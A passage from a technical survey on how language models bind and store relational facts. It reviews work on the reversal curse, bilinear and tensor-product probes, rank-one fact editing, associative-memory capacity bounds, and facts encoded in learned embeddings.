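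In the reversal curse, a model trained on "A is the parent of B" fails to infer that B is the child of A. Kim and colleagues suggest that this failure depends on how the model represents the relation, whereas researchers often attribute it to training on left-to-right prediction.

They trained models with 206 million parameters on 1,000 invented families of ten people, using eight relations such as "husband", "mother" and "son". For half of the families, the training data included all 36 facts. For the other half, it left out the 12 facts about fathers and mothers, which the models had to infer. For example, if Curtis is Emily's husband and Jacob is Curtis's son, then Jacob's father is Curtis.

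All 27 models learned their training facts perfectly, but their ability to infer the missing ones depended on weight decay, a training setting that shrinks the weights towards zero. With weak decay, they consistently failed. With stronger decay, some still failed but others inferred the missing facts almost perfectly, even when only the random starting point differed. Left-to-right training therefore doesn't make the reversal curse inevitable, at least when the data contains many complete examples of how the relations fit together.

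### Probing for the bilinear form

Kim and colleagues compared three probes at every layer. The linear probe was a relation map from the Jacobian method. The translational probe added a constant vector for each relation to the subject's vector. For the bilinear probe, they fitted M to the vectors of 1,250 people and tested it on people from other families. Family members share a surname, and each relation has three possible answers per family, so a probe that ignored the subject would be right a third of the time.

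In models that had overcome the reversal curse, the bilinear probe peaked above 95% in layers 6 to 9 of 12, while the other two probes stayed near or below one third. In models that still had the curse, all three probes did poorly on average, although a few of those models had a working linear map for individual relations.

The gap between the bilinear and linear probes is less informative than it looks, because the bilinear probe also applies a linear map to the subject. Its score is the dot product of the result, Mᵀs, with the object's vector. The probes differ mainly in their target and in how the researchers obtained the matrix. For the bilinear probe, the target is the object's vector in the same layer, and the researchers trained M on many labelled pairs. The linear probe uses measured slopes to predict the final-layer state. A linear map trained to predict the object's vector in the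 same layer would be a fairer comparison.

Kim and colleagues next tested whether the matrices follow the rules of family relations. The transpose of the "husband" matrix identified wives, and the product of the matrices for "mother" and "husband" identified fathers. Both tests worked in the same middle layers, and only in the models without the curse.

The transpose test provides little evidence beyond the probe's accuracy. The wife facts are exactly the husband facts reversed, and the fitting formula treats subjects and objects alike, so with the same settings it must give "wife" the transpose of the "husband" matrix. The product test is stronger, because the formula does not force the product of two fitted matrices to match the matrix for a third relation.

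### Edits that spread to related facts

The bilinear form could also explain why edits often fail to change related facts, as with the edit to Canada's capital in GPT-2 XL. Kim and colleagues changed who a model treats as a person's husband by training the output weights of one MLP layer on that single fact. For each model, they made the same 50 edits at each layer. After such an edit, a consistent model should also change the husband's wife and the children's father, but not facts such as who is whose brother.

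Nearly every edit changed the intended fact, whether or not the model had the reversal curse. But related facts changed reliably only in models without the curse, which also preserved unrelated facts better. Across models, the bilinear probe's peak accuracy explained 94% of the variation in how well edits spread to related facts.

That figure does not show that the bilinear structure causes edits to spread. Many of the models either learned how family relations fit together or failed to, so almost any measure that separates these two groups would correlate strongly with the result. To test whether the structure plays a causal role, researchers would have to change the part of the activations that M uses and see whether the inferred facts change. Kim and colleagues suggest that particular attention heads compute the bilinear score, since attention also compares pairs of vectors by multiplication,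 but they have not tested this.

Editing worked best at layers 1 to 4, earlier than the layers where the bilinear probe worked best. This agrees with Hase and colleagues' finding that the best place to edit a fact need not be where another method locates it. Kim and colleagues suggest that an early edit changes the representation while the model is still forming it.

They also don't show whether large models trained on ordinary text have this structure. Family relations have exact inverses and combine by simple rules, and the models saw each family's facts in 1,000 different orders. Few facts in ordinary text are that regular or repeated that often.

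### A tensor for the whole network

In *TensorLens*, Atad, Zimerman and colleagues (2026) build a tensor from the network itself instead of fitting one to its facts. They run the model on a prompt and then hold fixed everything that makes it nonlinear: the attention weights, the factors that rescale each vector, and the ratio of each MLP neuron's output to its input. With ReLU, this ratio is 1 for a positive input and 0 for a negative one. Each layer is then linear, so they can multiply all the layers together to get the tensor.

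Attention mixes token positions while MLP blocks mix coordinates, so the result needs four indices: position and coordinate for the input, and the same for the output. If T_ij is the matrix that links input position j to output position i, then, leaving out constant terms,

outputᵢ = Σⱼ T_ij xⱼ

With the constants included, this reproduces the model's output exactly for that prompt. For ten tokens in GPT-J, the tensor would have about 1.7 billion entries. Atad and colleagues therefore compute only the part for the output position they need, and they tested models with up to a billion parameters.

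The tensor differs from a Jacobian because it ignores how the fixed parts would change with the input. For the function x² at x = 3, the Jacobian method gives the line 6x − 9, while treating x² as x times a fixed 3 gives 3x. Both are exact at 3. At 4, where the true value is 16, the Jacobian line gives 15 and the fixed-multiplier line gives 12. At 1, where the true value is 1, the Jacobian line gives −3 and the fixed-multiplier line gives 3. Fixing the multiplier is less accurate near the original input but can be more accurate further away, which may help when researchers apply an average over a few subjects to a new one.

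Atad and colleagues averaged the tensors from three prompts about the same relation and used the average to predict Pythia-1B's answers for new subjects. Its predictions matched the model's answers more often than those of Jacobian maps did on most of the relations they tested. On some relations, such as the typical age of people in an occupation, both methods did little better than guessing.

The test put the Jacobian maps at a disadvantage. Both methods started from the token embeddings, where Hernandez and colleagues had found that such maps work less well than after the early layers. The tensor also takes the whole prompt as input, while a Jacobian map uses only the subject. Atad and colleagues kept only test prompts for which the model's top 20 predictions included the correct object, and all the prompts for a relation had to have the same number of tokens.

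The indices of this tensor are positions and coordinates, not subjects, relations and objects, and its entries change with every prompt. It therefore describes how the model processes a given sentence. Its success on these relations is not evidence that the model stores facts as a single tensor.

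## Relations as tensor products of roles and fillers

Tensors can also describe a single activation. This idea comes from cognitive science, where researchers asked how a neural network could represent who did what to whom.

### Why a sum of directions is not enough

Suppose a model represents a sentence by adding one vector per word. If "cats" is (2, 1) and "dogs" is (1, 3), they add up to (3, 4) in both "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats". "Chase" adds the same vector to each, so the two sentences have identical representations. To tell them apart, the network has to bind each word to its position, which cognitive scientists call the binding problem.

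The model could instead learn separate directions for "cats as subject" and "cats as object". But with 50,000 words and ten positions, it would need 500,000 directions, and learning the direction for "cats as subject" would not help it represent "cats as object".

In *Analysis of Distributed Representation of Constituent Structure in Connectionist Systems* (1987), Smolensky proposed building these combinations from shared parts. He worked out the mathematics in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990).

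### Binding and unbinding

A role is a position in a structure, such as subject, and a filler is whatever occupies it, such as "cats". Every role and every filler has its own vector. To bind a filler f to a role r, Smolensky takes their tensor product f ⊗ r, which for two vectors is the same as the outer product. The representation of the whole structure is the sum

T = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

Let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (1, 1). Leaving out the verb, the two sentences now have different representations:

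| Sentence | Subject binding | Object binding | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | (2, 0) and (1, 0) | (1, 1) and (3, 3) | (3, 1) and (4, 3) |
| Dogs chase cats | (1, 0) and (3, 0) | (2, 2) and (1, 1) | (3, 2) and (4, 1) |

Each cell gives the two rows of a matrix.

Unbinding recovers the filler of a role by multiplying the matrix by a vector whose dot product is 1 with that role and 0 with every other role. For the subject, that vector is (1, −1). Multiplying the first sum by it gives (3 − 1, 4 − 3) = (2, 1), which is "cats". The second gives (3 − 2, 4 − 1) = (1, 3), which is "dogs".

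Smolensky proved that unbinding is exact if the role vectors are linearly independent, which requires at least as many dimensions as roles. A simpler method multiplies by the role vector itself, but this works only if the roles are at right angles. In the example, it gives (3, 4), the same useless mixture as the plain sum. In general, the result for role i also includes the filler of role j, with weight rⱼ·rᵢ / ‖rᵢ‖² relative to the correct filler. A network can therefore represent more roles than it has dimensions if some interference is acceptable, as with superposition.

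Adding two structures can also make them ambiguous. If a network adds "Astrid was born in Singapore" to "Colin was born in Malaysia", the sum contains two subjects and two objects, with no record of which belong together. Smolensky describes the same problem for pairs of letters and avoids it by binding each letter to its neighbour. For facts, this would mean binding Astrid directly to Singapore. Including the relation as a third vector gives a three-way outer product, and a sum of such products is the kind of tensor that held the eight facts about Astrid, Bernard and Colin.

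Roles and fillers could also describe what a model knows about one entity. In a strict version of the tensor account, the vector for France might contain Paris ⊗ capital + euro ⊗ currency, with the relations as roles. Because unbinding is linear, a linear map would recover the filler for each relation, and these maps would differ only in their unbinding vectors. But researchers have so far mostly looked for role-filler structure in sequences, game boards and sentences, not in stored facts.

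### An early test on recurrent networks

McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, studied recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. An encoder compressed up to six digits into one vector, and a decoder used that vector to produce an output, such as the same digits in reverse. The researchers chose a set of roles, then trained role vectors, filler vectors and a matrix W so that

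ĥ = W vec(T)

came as close as possible to the encoder's vector. Here vec(T) is T written out as a single list of numbers. They then gave ĥ to the original decoder, without retraining it, and counted how often it produced the right output.

| Task | Position from left | Position from right | Both positions | No position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the digits | 87% | 11% | 99% | 0% |
| Reverse them | 6% | 99% | 100% | 0% |
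| Alternate between the two ends | 27% | 18% | 99% | 0% |
| Sort them | 90% | 90% | 92% | 89% |

The networks seem to have learned whatever roles their task required. For sorting, which does not depend on the original order, a "bag of words" scheme that gives every item the same role did almost as well as the other schemes. The networks that read the digits in both directions did not fit any of the schemes tested, although they were also worse at their task.

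The results were much weaker for natural sentences. McCoy and colleagues approximated the vectors of four sentence encoders and checked whether classifiers trained on the original vectors gave the same predictions for the approximations. For judging sentiment, paraphrase and similarity, a bag of words did about as well as any set of roles. Roles sometimes helped in deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For one encoder, positions in the sentence's grammatical tree raised agreement from 58% to 76%. For another, no set of roles raised it above 37%. They suggest that the encoders' training had not required much attention to sentence structure.

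### Squares and colours in Othello

In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) looked for shared parts among directions that linear probes had already found. They used OthelloGPT, an eight-layer transformer trained to predict moves from 20 million games of Othello. The model's input is only a list of moves, but linear probes can read the state of the board from its activations. Each of the 64 squares is empty, holds a piece of the player about to move, or holds an opponent's piece, so the probes need 64 × 3 = 192 directions.

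Lee and colleagues replaced these with one vector rₛ for each square and one vector f꜀ for each state, which they call its colour. A learned linear map turns the activation into a binding matrix B, and the probe's score for colour c on square s is

rₛᵀ B f꜀

This probe used 52 numbers per square and two per colour, and it classified 99% of squares correctly. It had 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the separate linear probes. Multiplying its parts together gave directions very similar to those of the separate probes.

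The researchers tested whether the 192 directions simply have low rank, in which case any compression would work. They kept only the largest singular values of the matrix of linear probes. With about as many parameters as the factored probe, the compressed matrix read only 85% of squares correctly. This comparison favours the factored probe, because the researchers trained it to read the board but did not retrain the compressed matrix.

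High accuracy does not show that the model itself uses square and colour vectors, because a probe of the same type reached 99% on artificial activations in which every combination of square and colour had its own random vector. The arrangement of the square vectors is better evidence. About 60% of the nearest neighbours of a square's vector belonged to adjacent squares, although nothing in the probe's design specifies which squares are adjacent. Distances in rows and columns explained 54% of the variation in similarity between square vectors, compared with 24% for the artificial activations.

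Lee and colleagues also changed a square's colour in B and mapped that change back to the activation. The model's predicted moves then matched the altered board almost perfectly. But adding an ordinary linear probe's direction worked about as well, so the experiment supports both descriptions of the board equally.

Othello suits this method well because every square has exactly one colour, almost every combination of square and colour occurs in the training games, and the researchers knew the roles and fillers in advance. Facts about the world are less regular. A city has no spouse, a person may have had several employers, and nobody has a list of the roles a language model uses. Lee and colleagues do not claim that OthelloGPT computes tensor products or has separate subspaces for squares and colours.

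### One formula behind four methods

If activations do have role-filler structure, this could explain why several interpretability methods work. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, fitted the formula

ĥ = W vec(T) + b

to the vectors that several models compute for sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", with 77 possible occupations and five verbs. They then derived four methods from it:

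- **Analogies.** Changing the subject from "actor" to "linguist" changes the vector by W vec((f_linguist − f_actor) ⊗ r_subject). The other terms cancel, so the change is the same whatever the verb and object are.
- **Linear probes.** A probe approximately reverses W, unbinds a role, and compares the result with the vectors of the known fillers.
- **Sparse autoencoders.** Each feature corresponds to one filler in one role, such as "actor" as subject.
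- **Activation patching.** Copying an activation from a sentence with a different subject removes one binding and adds another.

Probes built from the formula largely matched the accuracy of trained probes. Across layers and token positions in three language models, the effects of calculated patches had a correlation above 0.999 with those of real patches. The formula fit the activations themselves less closely. It explained over 90% of the variance in models designed to produce sentence embeddings, but the only figure reported for ordinary language models, based on the vector at the full stop, is over 60%.

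Role-filler structure implies that these methods should work, but they would also work if "actor as subject" and "actor as object" had unrelated directions. For example, changing the subject would still change the vector by a constant amount. The formula in the patching experiment could even have fit unrelated directions, because it used 128 numbers per filler for only 82 words, which allowed the matrix W to give every combination of word and role an arbitrary vector. The role-filler hypothesis differs in claiming that the two uses of "actor" share a filler vector. Researchers can test this claim by fitting the formula without certain combinations and checking whether it predicts them. Zhang and McCoy report success in an exploratory experiment of this kind.

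### Replacing a model's vectors with a formula

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) ran that test on a larger scale in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, and also tested whether a language model can work from the formula alone. They gave GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, six tasks: arithmetic, logical syllogisms, predicting the output of short programs, and three kinds of sentence rewriting.

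For each task they defined roles such as "adjective describing the object", and assumed that each token's vector contains bindings for that token and all the tokens before it. They fitted the formula separately at each layer. Then they replaced the model's vectors for the input tokens at every layer with vectors computed from the formula, kept the original vectors for the instructions and other fixed text, and let the model write its answer. Average accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points, with the largest fall in arithmetic. Formulas in which each token's vector contained only that token's own binding did worse.

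The researchers also edited single bindings. From the model's representation of "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vector for "polite" as object adjective and added the vector for "polite" as subject adjective. When asked to put the sentence in the present tense, the model wrote about polite economists. Such edits to adjectives worked 98% of the time, and the average success rate over 31 kinds of edit in the six tasks was 90%. Replacing a word usually required editing only the vectors at that word, but moving a word to a new role also required editing the vectors of other tokens.

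To test new combinations, they left certain pairs out when fitting the formula. In experiments with lists of letters, for example, they fitted it without any list that had C in third position. If every pair had an unrelated vector, the other pairs would not help predict the missing vectors. At best, one could place all the familiar items and guess where the rest go, which would succeed one time in six with three new pairs. In GPT-OSS, when there were several new pairs, the formula did substantially better than such guessing in every task except arithmetic. This is the best evidence that the model uses the same filler vectors in different roles.

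This result does not show that the model uses tensor products in particular. McCoy and colleagues point out that all the major alternative binding schemes are special cases of their formula, because W can convert a tensor product into any of them. They also chose the roles themselves, and a formula with more detailed roles than the model's own could fit just as well.

Another of their experiments is harder to interpret. They trained a decoder to reconstruct complex sentences from GPT-OSS's middle-layer vector at the full stop. It reproduced 71% of sentences exactly from the model's own vectors, but 96% from the formula's approximations of them. They conclude that the model has a noisy version of the structure that the formula implements precisely. But the formula receives the correct words and positions as input, so it may also restore information that the model's vectors have partly lost.

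### Facts stated in the prompt

Two studies examine how a model binds the parts of a fact given in its prompt, such as where an invented person lives. They do not show how a model stores facts from training. Both find that models track the order in which a text mentions things, but a fact that appears in many training documents, such as Paris being the capital of France, has no such fixed order.

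*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) studies how Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B process texts that state several facts about each of several people or things. The researchers numbered the entities and relations in order of appearance. In a text that gives Sean's birthplace (Phoenix) and home (Perm), followed by Jose's birthplace (Austin) and home (Berlin), "Berlin" has entity number 2 and relation number 2. A regression on the layer 15 activation at words like "Berlin" predicted both numbers almost perfectly from two to five directions. When the researchers plotted the activations along the two main directions, the points formed a grid with one cell for each pair of numbers.

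To test whether the models use this grid, the researchers asked questions such as "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", which do not name the relation. They moved the activation at "Berlin" across the plane in small steps and measured the logit of "Berlin" as the answer. The logit was highest inside the original cell and fell as the activation moved away. Disturbing activations within the plane greatly reduced accuracy, while disturbing them along random directions had little effect. Shifting the relation number at the example answer, "Perm", lowered the logit of the original answer and raised the logit of the answer from the next relation.

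Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, looked at the end of the question instead of at the words in the text. The prompts listed facts such as "Petra eats the buckwheat" and "Freya eats the amaranth". The hypothesis is that, at some middle layer, the vector at the last token is approximately

h = c + aₚ

where c depends on the prompt and aₚ is an "address" for the p-th fact, the same in every prompt. Switching from a question about the first fact to one about the second should then always change h by a₂ − a₁.

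Zhou estimated these changes by averaging over many prompts, then added them to questions about new lists of four facts with different names and foods. The table shows how often the model gave the answer that belonged to the intended fact.

| Vector added | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change from other prompts | 84.1% | 53.9% | 36.2% |
| Change measured in the same prompt | 96.9% | 96.4% | 91.9% |
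| Random vector of the same length | at most 0.01% | at most 0.01% | at most 0.01% |

The shared address is therefore usually enough in Qwen, but in Llama something specific to the prompt seems to matter too. In short paragraphs with varied wording and unrelated sentences, the success rates for the average change fell to 44.5%, 42.4% and 14.0%.

The address seems to depend on the order of the facts rather than the order of the names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third person but belongs to the second fact. In all three models, the vectors for questions about people like Carol were closer to the average for the second fact than to the average for the third in at least 96% of cases. Vectors that Zhou computed from lists of names without facts selected the intended answer at most 3.9% of the time, compared with 71.3%, 41.7% and 10.3% for vectors computed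 with facts and scaled to the same length.

Neither code requires a tensor product. In the grid of Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, a cell's position is the sum of a step for the entity and a step for the relation. Adding several positions together would lose track of which entity goes with which relation, since (1, 1) + (2, 2) equals (1, 2) + (2, 1). But a transformer keeps a separate vector for every token, so the positions of different attributes don't have to be added together. A model needs a richer code only when one vector has to hold several bindings, as the vectors in GPT-OSS appear to do.

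## Facts stored in weights or in embeddings

A model can read a fact directly from a prompt that states it, but a fact learned in training has to come from the model's parameters. These consist of the embedding table, which holds one vector per token, and the weight matrices in the attention and MLP blocks, which process those vectors. On one account, the vector for France is an arbitrary label, and the matrices link it to Paris. On another, training shapes the vector so that it already encodes Paris, and the matrices only extract the information needed to answer the question.

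### A matrix as an associative memory

The first account builds on the linear associative memory, an idea from the early 1970s. This is a single matrix that stores many pairs of vectors, each with a key k and a value v, as a sum of outer products:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …

Multiplying W by a key recalls its value:

W kᵢ = (kᵢ·kᵢ) vᵢ + Σⱼ (kⱼ·kᵢ) vⱼ

The sum over all the other pairs is the interference. Kowshik and Feucht (2024), in *Factual Association*, point out that recall is exact if the keys have length one and are at right angles to each other. Only d such keys fit in d dimensions, so a memory that stores more will have some error.

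Suppose the keys for France and Spain are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the values for French and Spanish are (1, 0) and (0, 1). W then has the rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying it by the key for France gives (1, 0.6). The 0.6 is interference from Spain, but French still scores higher. Interference from facts with the same answer can add up. If we add Mexico, with the key (0.6, −0.8) and the value for Spanish, the second row becomes (1.2, 0). Multiplying W by the key for France now gives (1, 1.2), so the memory returns "Spanish".

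In the key-value reading of an MLP, each neuron has its own key and value. Here, all the facts share the whole matrix, and no row or column is specific to one fact.

### Editing a fact with a rank-one update

Meng and colleagues used this kind of memory to design ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the method that made Rome the capital of Canada in GPT-2 XL. They treat the second matrix of one MLP block as W. The key k\* is the block's vector of hidden activations at the last token of the subject, averaged over several texts. The value v\* is a block output that makes the model give the new answer. They find it by optimization, with a penalty for changing how the model describes the subject in general. The edited matrix is

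Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The added term is one outer product, so the update has rank one. C is the sum of each stored key's outer product with itself. Meng and colleagues estimate C from Wikipedia text. Multiplying by C⁻¹ turns the edit away from directions that other keys use.

We can apply this to the memory with only France and Spain, and change its output for France to "Spanish". C⁻¹k\* is (1, −0.75), which is at right angles to the key for Spain, and Λ is (−1, 0.4). The new matrix has the rows (0, 0.75) and (1, 0.5). France now gives (0, 1), and Spain still gives (0.6, 1). Spain's output doesn't change at all because there are only two keys in two dimensions. A real MLP block handles far more keys than it has dimensions, so C⁻¹ can only reduce the damage to other facts.

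Meng and colleagues tested the method on 7,500 false facts in GPT-2 XL. After the edit, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 100% of cases and 96.4% of rewordings. For similar subjects, the true answer was more probable than the new one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. They also tried Dai and colleagues' method of editing knowledge neurons, after which the new answer was more probable in only 28.7% of cases, compared with 22.2% without any edit.

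This comparison favours editing the whole matrix over editing single neurons. It is weaker evidence about where facts are stored, because the formula sends k\* to v\* for any W, even a random one. The results on rewordings and similar subjects are more informative, but Hase and colleagues' experiments imply that even these do not show where the original fact was stored.

### How many facts fit

A memory can store many facts despite interference, because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles and the errors from their overlaps partly cancel. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that with random keys and values, a d × d matrix can store about d² associations, up to logarithmic factors, as long as no two keys have the same answer. If the keys are exactly at right angles, the limit is d.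 An MLP with m neurons can store about md associations, again up to logarithmic factors.

They also studied a one-layer transformer that has to find a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens and give the answer. It can store all the facts if either its attention parameters or its MLP parameters grow roughly in proportion to the number of facts. They proved this with two constructions. In the first, attention adds the subject's vector to the relation's vector, and the MLP uses the sum as a key. The second has no MLP. Attention maps the subject to the sum of all the answers for that subject, and the relation to the sum of all the answers for that relation. Only the correct answer appears in both sums.

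The second construction resembles the votes that Chughtai and colleagues found in Pythia. It works only if no two relations share a possible answer, which Nichani and colleagues assume. For example, if Astrid was born in Singapore and lives in Malaysia, the model would give both countries equal support when asked where she was born.

The guarantee for MLPs includes a very large logarithmic factor. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) reduced it with a two-step design in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*. An encoder maps each key to a short code for its answer, and a linear decoder expands the code into a vector that scores highest for that answer. With V possible answers, the code needs only about log V numbers, and each number requires about two parameters per key. The table leaves out constant factors.

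| Method | Parameters needed for K facts |
|---|---|
| Theoretical minimum | K log V |
| Storing a full d-dimensional output for each key | K d |
| Nichani and colleagues | K log¹² V |
| Dugan and colleagues | K log V / ρ² |

The number ρ, which Dugan and colleagues call decodability, measures how easily a linear readout can separate the answers' vectors. When the vectors crowd together, ρ is small and storing the facts takes more parameters. ρ predicted the necessary size of both trained and constructed MLPs, explaining over 97% of the variation. But the trained MLPs needed only about a twentieth as many parameters as the constructed ones. The construction therefore accounts for how the parameter count grows with the number of facts, but training may find a different mechanism.

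*MLPs are Hebbians* reaches the same growth rate and connects it to interference. For F facts with random vectors, the gap between the score of the right answer and the best wrong one is at least

1 − c√(F log F / (md))

where c is a constant. The 1 is the signal, and the second term is a bound on the interference. A gap just above zero is enough for an isolated MLP but not inside a transformer, because attention passes on a key mixed with traces of other tokens.

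The same paper proves that almost any MLP can be rewritten exactly as an associative memory, whose output is a sum of stored values weighted by how similar the input is to each stored key. This is useful for calculating capacity, but it also means the description fits whether or not training stored facts that way, so evidence for the first account has to come from experiments.

To measure how much models can store, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on invented biographies, so they knew how much information the text contained. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits. A fact with 1,000 equally likely answers takes about 10 bits, so the model could store roughly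 1.4 billion such facts. Rounding the weights to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares this figure with a later estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models, and takes 2 to 4 bits as the plausible range. These totals give little information about where the facts are stored. Allen-Zhu and Li found that even models with no MLP layers stored close to 2 bits per parameter, so such models can store facts in their other parameters.

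### Answers inside the subject's vector

The constructions so far take the embeddings as given, but a real model learns its embeddings along with everything else. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) ask what a transformer can do with this freedom. They consider N subjects and R relations. Each relation pairs every subject with a different answer from a shared pool of N. They prove that a one-layer transformer can answer every question with embeddings of

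d = 6R log₂N + 1

numbers and an MLP whose width is also of order R log N. With 4,096 subjects and eight relations, d is 577. Doubling the number of subjects adds only 48.

Their construction works as follows:

1. Each possible answer gets a code of 6 log₂N entries, all 1 or −1, and no two codes are too similar.
2. A subject's vector consists of the codes of its R answers, one after another, followed by a 0.
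3. The vector for relation j is all zeros except for the number j in the last place.
4. Attention adds the two vectors.
5. The MLP keeps the j-th block and sets the others to zero.

For the last step, the MLP replaces each entry v in block ℓ with

ReLU(v − 2|ℓ − j|) − ReLU(−v − 2|ℓ − j|)

In block j the penalty 2|ℓ − j| is zero, so the result is v. In every other block the penalty is at least 2 and v is 1 or −1, so both ReLUs return zero.

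For example, let the codes be (1, −1) for Singapore and (1, 1) for Malaysia, with "born in" as relation 1 and "lives in" as relation 2. Astrid's vector is then (1, −1, 1, 1, 0). Adding the vector for "lives in" gives (1, −1, 1, 1, 2). The MLP clears the first block and leaves (1, 1), the code for Malaysia. Unlike the voting construction, this one works when two relations have the same possible answers.

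The subject's vector is a tensor product representation in Smolensky's sense, with relations as roles and answers as fillers, and the MLP unbinds the answers. A trained model can add the answers together as overlapping directions instead of keeping the blocks in separate coordinates, which is why Ravfogel and colleagues describe the vector as a superposition.

Facts take up about as much space in embeddings as in MLP weights. N subject vectors with on the order of R log N numbers each hold NR log N numbers in total, which is similar to what an associative memory needs for NR facts. Storing facts in embeddings could reduce computation, however, because the model reads only one row of the embedding table for each token but multiplies by the whole MLP.

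Questions that combine several facts, such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?", are harder. If the model has to answer without writing down intermediate steps, either its MLP must grow with the number of facts or each subject's vector must contain the answers to every chain of relations. With ten relations and three steps, that is 1,000 answers per subject. If the model writes down each intermediate answer, it can use that person's own vector for the next step, so the first subject's vector doesn't need to contain the answers to longer chains.

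Ravfogel and colleagues confirmed this pattern with 2,048 subjects, up to 16 relations and chains of up to four steps. Models trained to write out the correct intermediate answers were nearly perfect, but without those answers accuracy fell sharply as the chains grew longer.

### Learned and frozen embeddings

A proof that such a solution exists does not show that training finds it. To test this, Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects, with two to 16 relations. In a control, they froze the input embeddings at their random starting values and trained everything else, as in the setting Nichani and colleagues analyse.

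With learned embeddings, 128 dimensions were enough to memorize every fact at every number of relations, while frozen embeddings needed 512 dimensions for 16 relations. A second experiment varied the number of subjects, N, from 128 to 32,768, with eight relations and an MLP of only 64 neurons. The necessary dimension grew with log N for learned embeddings, as the theorem predicts, and in proportion to N for frozen ones.

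Three further tests looked for the mechanism:

- **Linear readout.** For each relation, they fitted a linear map from subjects' embeddings to answers and tested it on other subjects. With enough dimensions, it was nearly perfect for learned embeddings. For frozen ones, it was no better than chance.
- **Attribute swaps.** They used these maps to replace one answer in a subject's vector with another. The model usually gave the new answer for that relation and kept its old answers for the rest. They tried maps of several ranks and reported the best result for each model.
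- **New facts.** They invented a completely new set of random facts, calculated subject vectors that contained the new answers, and left the MLP as it was. The model answered a substantial share of the new questions without any retraining.

The last test is the strongest because an MLP that had stored links between particular subjects and answers should have been useless for the new facts. In the control models, where the MLP and attention weights had to store the links, accuracy on the new facts was close to chance.

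Models with learned embeddings also make different mistakes from models with frozen embeddings when they have too few dimensions. The table compares the two at similar accuracy, with 16 relations. Random guessing would produce each kind of error less than 0.4% of the time.

| Embeddings | Dimensions | Accuracy | Errors that give the same subject's answer for another relation | Errors that give a similar subject's answer |
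|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 24 | 6% | 78% | 3.2% |
| Frozen | 128 | 7% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Learned | 48 | 59% | 84% | 2.7% |
| Frozen | 256 | 55% | 39% | 0.5% |

With learned embeddings, the model usually gives an answer that fits the subject but not the relation, as it would if it answered "French" when asked for the capital of France. Ravfogel and colleagues compare this to hallucinations in which a language model confuses one capital with another. But a model that answers "Madrid" instead of "Paris" is giving another subject's answer to the right relation, which is rare in these results. Nichani and colleagues describe a closer match to that error. Early in training, their simplified model learns which answers suit a relation before it learns which one belongs to the subject, so it names a random capital.

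### Geometry that no single fact contains

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, use "geometric" in a related but different sense. Suppose the training text links Lyon to France and Marseille to France but never mentions the two cities together. An associative memory scores a pair of entities with vectors u and v as uᵀWv, and the vectors for Lyon and Marseille can be unrelated. In a geometric memory the score is u·v, and training moves the two cities' vectors close together, so they encode a connection that no training example contained.

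They tested this with a graph in which many paths of equal length branch out from one root. They trained a transformer on every link in the graph and on complete paths to some of the endpoints. Given any other endpoint, the model had to write the path from the root. The first step is the hard one because the correct branch depends on the endpoint. With an associative memory, the model would have to chain one lookup per link without training on the intermediate steps of that chain, and learning time should grow exponentially with the path's length. The model nevertheless learned the task, even on very large graphs, and its embeddings reflected the shape of the graph.

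Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that the usual explanations for this geometry fail. It appears even when the training data contains no paths, when the model has room for a plain lookup table, and when the geometric solution takes as many numbers to describe as the table. In a simpler two-layer model, they trace it to ordinary training's tendency to favour the broadest patterns in a graph. They leave the question open for transformers, and so far the evidence for this kind of reasoning comes only from symbolic tasks.

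The random facts in the previous experiments contain no such patterns, so the embeddings could hold only the answers themselves. Real facts involve both patterns and individual answers. If a model stores them geometrically, moving an entity's vector to change one fact could also disturb that entity's relations to many others.

### The evidence from pretrained models

Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for linear structure in five pretrained models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families. For each of 42 relations, they trained a linear probe to turn the subject's hidden state into the unembedding vector of the answer's first token. They scored each probe by the reciprocal of the correct token's rank among all tokens, so first place scores 1 and second place ½. The table averages the scores over the five models.

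| Subjects | Score from token embeddings | Score at best layer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Companies | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Buildings | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Programming languages | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Films | 0.29 | 0.44 |

They repeated the test on three of the models with facts aligned from Wikipedia and Wikidata, because a language model had compiled the original facts. The probes ranked the right token first for 53–55% of the new facts, while always giving the most common answer would have been right for 14–18%.

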